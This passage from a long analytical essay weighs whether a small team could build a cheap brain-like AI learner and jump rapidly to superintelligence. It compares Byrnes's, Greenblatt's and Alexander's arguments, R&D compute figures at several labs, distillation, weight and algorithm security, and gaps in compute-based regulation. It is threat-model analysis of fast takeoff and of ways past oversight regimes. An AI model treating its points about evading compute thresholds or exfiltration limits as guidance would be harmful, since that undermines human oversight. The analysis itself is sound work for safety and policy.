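The next premise is that the design of the whole brain fits in the genome. The constrained part of the genome has room for a program of up to about 2 million lines, so this premise supports calling the design simple only in comparison with the trillions of lines needed to list the brain's connections. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Hanson's cultural explanation weakens that point, because a small genetic change might have had large effects only after people began to accumulate knowledge.

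Byrnes then claims that language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. His test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Groups of people do this without help from any outside intelligence. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, whereas he thinks developers of language models expect to need a new research effort for each such skill. He states his claim about language models as a belief and doesn't argue for it. Of his premises, it is the most likely to be tested soon. Anthropic's agents have since carried out long research runs by themselves, but people chose the problems and judged the results, so those runs don't meet his test.

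The fourth premise concerns compute. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. He takes GPT-4's training run as 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. A fast gaming card performs about 10^14 operations a second and would need more than six years to do that many. His estimate of "many months" would require several times less compute. He expects researchers to actually use something like ten H100 chips, which is more consistent with his other figures. At their top speed of about 10^15 operations a second each, ten H100s would finish in a little over three weeks. At the speed that nanochat's training achieves, they would take about two months.

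These numbers depend on his opinions about what the brain computes. A commenter under the post estimated that a human lifetime of brain activity takes very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times his figure, and that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. The leading companies spend far more than $200,000 on a training run, so the premise would hold even if his figure were 15 times too low. It would fail if an early version of the learner were a thousand times less efficient than the brain.

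The last premise is the most unusual. Byrnes thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive prototype from superintelligence. By "impressive" he means that the system can help with AI research, opens up large commercial opportunities, or is at least visibly intelligent. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress in language models, implies millions of person-years for the same progress, more than 30,000 times as much.

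His explanation is that language models get most of their power from imitating human text. Imitation gives them useful abilities early, but progress becomes hard near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, especially next to language models. Once it could reach human understanding on its own, though, nothing in particular would stop it there. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it, or let the copies share what they had learned.

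On this account, most of the research happens while few people are paying attention. Byrnes puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years or less, and doesn't rule out a single training run going from one to the other within a week. In 2025, he expected the new kind of AI to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

He contrasts his reasoning with that of people who expect fast progress from language models by using a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

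rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. In the language-model scenario, improvement gets harder, but AI systems supply so much research effort that progress speeds up anyway. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low after the right discovery, so an ordinary research group would be enough for rapid progress. He thinks an AI that can do excellent AI research would already be able to do nearly everything else, and its self-improvement would only shorten the final stage of development.

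### The 2026 addition on small improvements

One objection to expecting a sudden jump is that language models also have a simple core, yet they took years of improvements to reach their current ability. Byrnes addressed this in a July 2026 note in *Foom & Doom 1* that points to his post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The post starts from three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves about every six to eight months. In the note, Byrnes calls it somewhat misleading to describe this progress as a long tail of algorithmic improvements that add up to many orders of magnitude. To the extent that such a tail exists, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like learner would not share.

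MIT FutureTech's experiments give him some support, since most of the gain came from changes whose benefit grows with compute, and the other changes together gave only a 2.6× gain. If a new learner needed little compute and its other refinements were equally small, a small group might complete them quickly.

But the largest gain in that study came from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM was modest in small runs. A brain-like learner might also show its advantage only at large scale, and its developers would then need far more than ten chips to notice it. The MIT figures also leave out post-training, for which developers had to build tasks and graders as well as code. Byrnes's addition therefore weakens the comparison with language models, but it is not direct evidence for his figure of 30 person-years.

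### Would weaker versions come first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case that weaker versions of AGI would come first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before the full one. That AGI would already transform the economy and military power, so the full version would arrive in a world that had changed a great deal. A gradual takeoff in this sense can still be very fast by ordinary standards.

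Christiano took over the gradual side of the argument from Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced faster than brain scanning. But his doubts about single big insights don't depend on that forecast.

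Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a baseball bat with a new shape that appeared in 2025, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that has remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize but might have an elegant proof. Most of these examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, which is a fair answer to people who say that a better learner would already exist if it were possible. But only the chain reaction also brought a huge increase in power when it first worked, and physicists could explain that increase by the energy stored in atomic nuclei. Byrnes has no comparable theory of how a brain-like learner's ability would grow.

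Byrnes's second answer is that smooth progress would require a bottleneck that lets the prototype do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He doesn't see what that bottleneck could be. Once researchers understand in outline how the brain figures things out, he expects about 100,000 neuroscience papers to help them past any remaining difficulty.

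Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggested in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1* that the first version of the new learner might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that making it more efficient would take real research. In the meantime, companies with enormous data centers could run the inefficient version. He expects somebody to use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

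Greenblatt also disputes that a simple core implies a short project. He says a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet developers still needed many years to reach today's systems. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model. Byrnes replies that people overstate the brain's complexity, and that language models took many years to develop because they depend on data and compute.

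Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about Go. Byrnes uses AlphaZero as a model of a learner that is hard to bring up to human level but easy to take beyond it. Greenblatt notes that programs took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. From AlphaGo Zero's training curve, he estimates that ten times as much compute improves a player by two to four standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much human players vary in skill. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above average, and a program well beyond the world champion might be 7.5 above. Covering that gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. Greenblatt thinks 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase is more realistic for general AI near the level of top experts. At that rate, the same gap would take almost 40,000 times as much compute.

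| Gain from ten times the compute | Extra compute for a gain of 5.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | about 24× |
| 2 standard deviations | about 560× |
| 1.2 standard deviations | about 38,000× |

A company that starts with ten chips but owns 100,000 could cover the first two rows in weeks. The last row would take about 380,000 chips, or a run nearly four times as long on the 100,000 it owns. How sudden the jump is therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody can measure before the learner exists.

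Greenblatt also suggests that developers would combine a half-finished brain-like learner with imitation of human text and get useful results earlier, making the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. If a module in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would lose the chance to notice that she hadn't understood him. Greenblatt answers that language models learn from text in more flexible ways. Developers need only find some use for the text, even if the brain's own algorithm wouldn't use it. Companies have a strong motive to try, so his prediction seems safer. It is less clear that the combination would outperform an ordinary language model, and if it didn't, it would give no early warning.

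Another commenter argued from evolution, which keeps a change only if it helps at once. The brain's design should therefore combine many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If there were 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a weak or expensive AGI, and then work for years on the rest. But researchers don't have to rediscover the parts in the order evolution added them. A further commenter pointed out that engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece might see no motion until the last piece was in place. Similarly, Byrnes expects a brain-like AI with essential parts missing to do nothing that language models can't already do.

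### The learner's education

The right algorithm might also fail for lack of the right experience. Byrnes had claimed that a correct theory of the cortex would allow simulations to do whatever people do. A reader replied that bright children can teach themselves a great deal without school, but that they grow up among adults, books and tools, and that nobody has become brilliant in isolation. Byrnes changed his wording to say that a correct theory "could" be turned into such simulations.

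He still thinks the environment would be easy to supply. His minimal version is a simulated world in which the AI can move around and stack blocks, plus free use of the internet, especially YouTube. Setting this up would take a programmer little work, but it would give the AI a very large amount of data. As with a language model, most of the information in the finished system would come from what people had written and filmed. Because this material already exists, learning from it need not slow the takeoff much. Learning would take longer if the AI had to practice in the physical world or wait for people to answer it, and faster chips would not shorten those delays.

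Greenblatt put the overall chance of the extreme scenario at about 3%. In that scenario, a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thought a jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress was more likely, with a chance of about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any time before extreme superintelligence.

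He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence against a sudden takeoff, because a gradual takeoff predicts it and a sudden one predicts little about it. He puts the strength of this evidence at about two to one, which would lower a 50% probability of a sudden takeoff to about 33%, but a 99% probability only to 98%. Byrnes can therefore accept the evidence and keep his view if he had strong reasons for it to begin with.

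### How near is a new paradigm?

Some people find the need for a new kind of learner reassuring, on the assumption that it must be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to argue that it may not be. The law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if t years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of waiting more than x further years is

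t ÷ (t + x).

The median wait for the next breakthrough is then t years, where t is the time since the last one, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within t/3 years. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, which gives a median of nine years and a 25% chance within three. Counting from 2010, as the start of modern deep learning, gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

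The calculation depends mostly on how basic the necessary change is. For an advance as basic as the multilayer perceptron, which Alexander dates to 1967, the same formula gives a 25% chance within about 20 years. If AGI needs two advances, one after the other, the wait is longer. Alexander argues that AGI will probably keep neural networks and deep learning, because the brain is a neural network and deep learning looks like a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. He also thinks the growing number of AI researchers should shorten the wait. Lindy's law uses no information about AI, so it is best read as a reason not to be confident that a new paradigm is decades away.

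Alexander and Byrnes both think a new paradigm could come fairly soon, but Alexander expects a smoother transition. He writes that new paradigms have let progress continue when an older method stopped turning compute into results efficiently. If that happened to language models, laboratories would try the alternatives they already had, and progress would resume from about the same level and at about the same rate. This is plausible for a method that needs large data centers, since the companies that own them would adopt it first. But Byrnes has in mind a method that needs very little compute, and few past paradigm changes have involved such a method.

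### The gradual route through AI research

AI could also improve rapidly without any single discovery, by speeding up AI research. Astral Codex Ten describes this route in a post on Tom Davidson, who has modeled takeoff. Early systems such as OpenAI's programming model Codex speed up the research a little. Later ones help more, for example by predicting good settings for a training run. Systems close to human ability could do most of the research. Progress speeds up throughout, and the last stages take much less time than the first.

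A simple calculation explains this pattern. Suppose AI does a share f of the research work and does it s times as fast as people. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

Anthropic's average speedup of 52× on making a training program run faster is a useful value for s. If such work were a fifth of all research and the rest continued at the same speed, research as a whole would go only about 1.24 times as fast.

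| Share of research that AI speeds up 52-fold | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 8.5× |
| 99% | 34× |
| 100% | 52× |

Raising automation from 0 to 50% only doubles the pace of research, while raising it from 90% to 99% quadruples it. A steady increase in automation can therefore look unimportant for a long time and then matter a great deal. The calculation ignores any change in the kind of research people choose to do. It also treats waiting for experiments like any other work, although better software does not remove the weeks that a large training run takes on a fixed number of chips.

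There is evidence for this route, but it comes mostly from the easier parts of research. People chose the goals for the agents that sped up nanochat and for Anthropic's agents, and Prime Intellect's agents struggled to come up with new methods, which a search for a new paradigm needs most. Byrnes expects language models to remain helpful tools for such a search, comparable to PyTorch. He isn't sure it would matter if they found the new paradigm themselves, because in his view the dangerous period begins after the discovery.

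Even the experiments on scaling don't determine whether this route would lead to runaway improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that gains that grow with compute can support arguments for or against an explosion driven by software alone, depending on the rest of the model. If better algorithms mostly appear when researchers can use more chips, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would slow down. If the existing chips are enough to reveal large gains, the researchers could make a lot of progress before they needed more.

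### Short ideas that spread slowly, long systems that change quickly

The core of the transformer takes a few dozen lines of code, but its effects came gradually. Any competent programmer could copy that code after 2017. ChatGPT, which Alexander calls the first commercially successful product based on the transformer, appeared five years later. He attributes most of the delay to scaling up.

The transformer used compute much more efficiently than the LSTM, but its predictions were only moderately better. By the MIT group's extrapolation, an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute to match a transformer at 2017 budgets. Under the fitted curves, the transformer's loss at equal compute was only about 25% closer to the lowest possible value than the LSTM's. The abilities that made transformers famous came later, with larger training runs.

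A new program would not have to repeat those years of scaling. Alexander notes that a laboratory willing to bet on a new idea in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain. A short program that arrives today could therefore take effect much faster than the transformer did.

Human culture is an example of a system that takes a long description but can still cross a threshold. A list of everything a society knows would be enormous, and no single item on it explains human dominance. Hanson argued that culture gave only minor benefits until language, free hands and wide ranges supported it well enough. Suppose each generation forgets 3% of its skills and invents new ones equal to 2% of the total. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, the society has 13% of the skills it began with. If better language cuts the forgetting to 1%, it ends up with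 seven times as many as it began with. Hanson used this history to argue against Yudkowsky's emphasis on deep insights, but it has the same kind of threshold as Yudkowsky's reactor. In both, growth starts once gains exceed losses.

An AI agent built from a language model, outside tools and a lot of supporting code could change in a similar way. If a task has 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one such task in 23,000. At 99.9% it will finish more than a third of such tasks, and at 99.99% about nine in ten.

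## Could a small team find, run or copy such a program?

A small team that learned how a short general-AI program worked could probably copy it within months. Finding the program would be harder, because developers use several times as much compute on experiments as on the final training run. Whether a small team could run the program at full scale depends on how much compute the program needs. The strongest current models need far more compute than a small team can afford, but a new method might not.

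### What it costs to find a method

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so spending for part of the year was a projection.

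Smaller developers show the same pattern. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those figures with estimates for the companies' final training runs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted the chip-hours behind the Olmo 3 models in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues used training logs from Kyutai, the French laboratory that built the spoken-conversation model Moshi, in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

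| Developer | Compute for research and development | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, a year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, a year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Kyutai, Moshi without its text model | about 350 chip-years | under 4% |

The final runs' share at MiniMax falls to about 12% without its video models, whose compute Denain and Wu could only estimate within a wide range. The figures for all three companies also measure money, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

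The Moshi logs are the most relevant to a search for a new learner because the project combined routine and new work. Kyutai's total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the text model, which has a fairly standard design, and about 40 times for the main speech model, which had no close predecessor. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the logged compute.

These multiples matter less if each run is cheap. At nanochat's speed, on H100 chips rented for $2 an hour, the 2 × 10^22 operations that Byrnes guesses for a brain-like learner would cost roughly $30,000. Forty times that is $1.2 million, which a small team could raise. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI's ranges for the chips, their price and the length of the run imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even 6.5 times the lower figure is about $850 million.

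A multiple of 40 may be too low for an unknown algorithm, because Kyutai's researchers knew what they wanted to build and succeeded. Nobody has a comparable figure for researchers who look for a new learning algorithm and don't find one.

### Can research labor replace experiments?

A small team has few chips, so its chances depend partly on whether good researchers, or AI systems that do research, can manage with fewer experiments. Economists often model such a trade-off with the formula

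speed of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is compute for experiments and L is research labor, both equal to 1 at today's level, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with compute fixed at 1, even unlimited labor can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Top speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | about 6× |
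| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that labor and compute probably limit each other in AI research, as labor and machinery do in much of the economy. They cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that manufacturing studies compare factories with more or fewer workers, not smarter or faster ones, and that the ratio of labor to capital in these studies varies only about twofold. AI could multiply research labor by thousands.

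Forethought also argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This wouldn't help if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs were informative, because better algorithms don't make room for more of those. But the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that the number of these experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, although estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to exclude a modest slowdown.

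Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 or more within a year. But the AI researchers interviewed for its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labor would make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If those were top speeds, the maximum would be lower than Forethought's best guess implies, with ρ between −1 and about −0.23. The maximum could be higher, since the researchers stressed how uncertain they were and abundant labor is less than unlimited labor.

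In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If the two replace each other easily, a laboratory should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. The strength of this response is called the elasticity of substitution and equals 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity above 1 means that labor can make up for missing compute, while one below 1 means that a shortage of compute eventually stops progress.

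Their first calculation gave 2.58. Their second assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and, lacking better figures, set research compute at one-third of training compute for every firm in every year. The second calculation therefore assumes a constant number of large experiments, although that number is one of the quantities under study. The ratio probably isn't constant, since development's share of compute at the Allen Institute for AI grew from about half for an earlier family of models to 82% for Olmo 3.

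Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called this evidence inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They asked instead how much a better AI model raises research output. They measured models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. By their rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or compute if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

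Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, or about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high and that the gain per point is rising. To measure how far compute limits research, they suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both would cost less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October 2026, leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so it doesn't settle how far compute limits research.

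Even if labor can replace experiments, AI agents need compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A rich laboratory can therefore run more agents as well as more experiments. Its lead in progress may still be smaller than its lead in resources. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that if two research teams do the same work, the second adds almost nothing. If progress grew with the square root of research effort, for example, a laboratory with 100 times the effort would advance ten times as fast.

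### What small teams have achieved

The original transformer paper, published by Google researchers in 2017, has eight authors. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips, so the final run was cheap even then. But they worked at a company with a great deal of compute, and a footnote credits one of them with testing "countless model variants". Most of the transformer's value appeared later, when OpenAI and others trained far larger versions. A small group could likewise find a new learning program and still need a rich partner to show what it can do.

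DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, is the usual example of achieving more with fewer resources. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model puts the final training run at $5.576 million, or 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. SemiAnalysis put the chip purchases at more than $500 million over the company's history. If the final run made up 10 to 23% of the compute budget, as it did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, developing V3 took $25 million to $58 million of compute.

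DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, not counting the cost of V3 itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. So DeepSeek came close to o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the compute, a few months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

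Safe Superintelligence is betting on finding something new. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It had about 20 employees in early 2025 and had raised about $3 billion by the end of that year. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the company was less far behind larger companies in research compute than it looked, because they use much of their compute to serve customers. By then the company had not released a model, and neither it nor Keen Technologies had published a new general learner.

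| Team | People | Money or compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer group, 2017 | 8 authors | 8 chips for 3.5 days, final run only | The design behind most language models |
| DeepSeek, V3, 2024 | About 200 contributors | $5.6 million, final run only | A model close to the best on some tests |
| Kyutai, Moshi, 2024 | 8 authors | About $6 million of compute at $2 a chip-hour, without the text model | A model for live spoken conversation |
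| Safe Superintelligence, from 2024 | About 20 in early 2025 | About $3 billion raised | No released model by the end of 2025 |

Larger companies spend far more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026.

Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute will out-invent them. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. But having less compute gives smaller laboratories a reason to try risky ideas that save it, and they lose less when a run fails. DeepSeek found ways to do attention and reinforcement learning with less compute, and the Muon optimizer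 came out of a public contest, though these inventions improved the transformer rather than replacing it.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

A discovery at one laboratory can spread to others through gossip, new hires or published hints. Sometimes knowing that a goal is reachable is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute.

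A follower that fully understands a method still has to train a model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend most of their research compute on things other than final runs, although they can learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, which is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

A rival can also copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. This doesn't require learning how the developers trained the original. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks may have contained 100 billion tokens. Smaller copies perform worse. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights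 scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but not close it.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed models by a roughly constant interval. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that abilities that appear in the leading models will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This lag measures how quickly abilities spread, but it doesn't measure how quickly secrets spread, because it also depends on distillation and on how much compute the followers have. A short learning program that needed little compute would presumably spread faster, since nobody would have to wait for a large training run.

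### Can a laboratory keep a short algorithm secret?

Most published security advice for AI laboratories is about protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, focuses on them because a thief who steals the weights gets the combined product of compute, data and research. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

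A large weights file is easier to protect from theft because it takes longer to copy. If a laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 100,000 bytes a second, the 140 billion bytes of Llama 70B would take about 16 days to send out, long enough for somebody to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025 to protect its weights. Such limits can't protect a 10,000-byte learning program, which would take a tenth of a second to send. A researcher could also remember the idea and explain it at a new job.

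Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that securing algorithmic secrets was arguably more urgent than securing weights. Laboratories can protect a method by telling fewer people about it, but this slows research because the people who tune and debug the method have to understand it. Staff also change employers, and California, where several leading laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Secrecy may therefore give a laboratory a lead of months, but it is unlikely to keep a short method exclusive for years.

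A secret method is worth more to a copier when finding it took more compute. At the ratios in the Moshi logs, someone who obtained a novel method could skip up to 39 of every 40 units of compute, though in practice they would have to repeat some of the experiments.

### What a cheap method would do to compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to identify the models that need the most oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. These thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous abilities require a great deal of compute.

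Byrnes's hypothetical learner would need 500 times less training compute than the European threshold of 10^25 operations. More efficient methods have already weakened the assumption that capable models exceed this threshold, since R1's estimated 4 × 10^24 operations fall below it, while the guess for o1 is above it.

Regulators could lower the threshold, but one low enough to include a $30,000 training run would also cover many university projects and ordinary commercial models. They could also count the compute used in experiments. Denain and Wu note that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean only the final run. Counting all development compute would raise the total for Olmo 3 more than fivefold. But even 40 runs of Byrnes's learner would use 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

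Rules could also depend on what a model can do. The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users. But the Commission would have to know about the model, and a team that trained one on ten rented chips might not show it to anyone before releasing it.

Even if a method needed little compute, a compute threshold would still apply to its largest versions. If the learner's ability kept growing with compute, companies with big data centers would soon run it above 10^25 operations and come under the rules. The rules would not cover the team that discovered it or anyone who copied it on a small budget.
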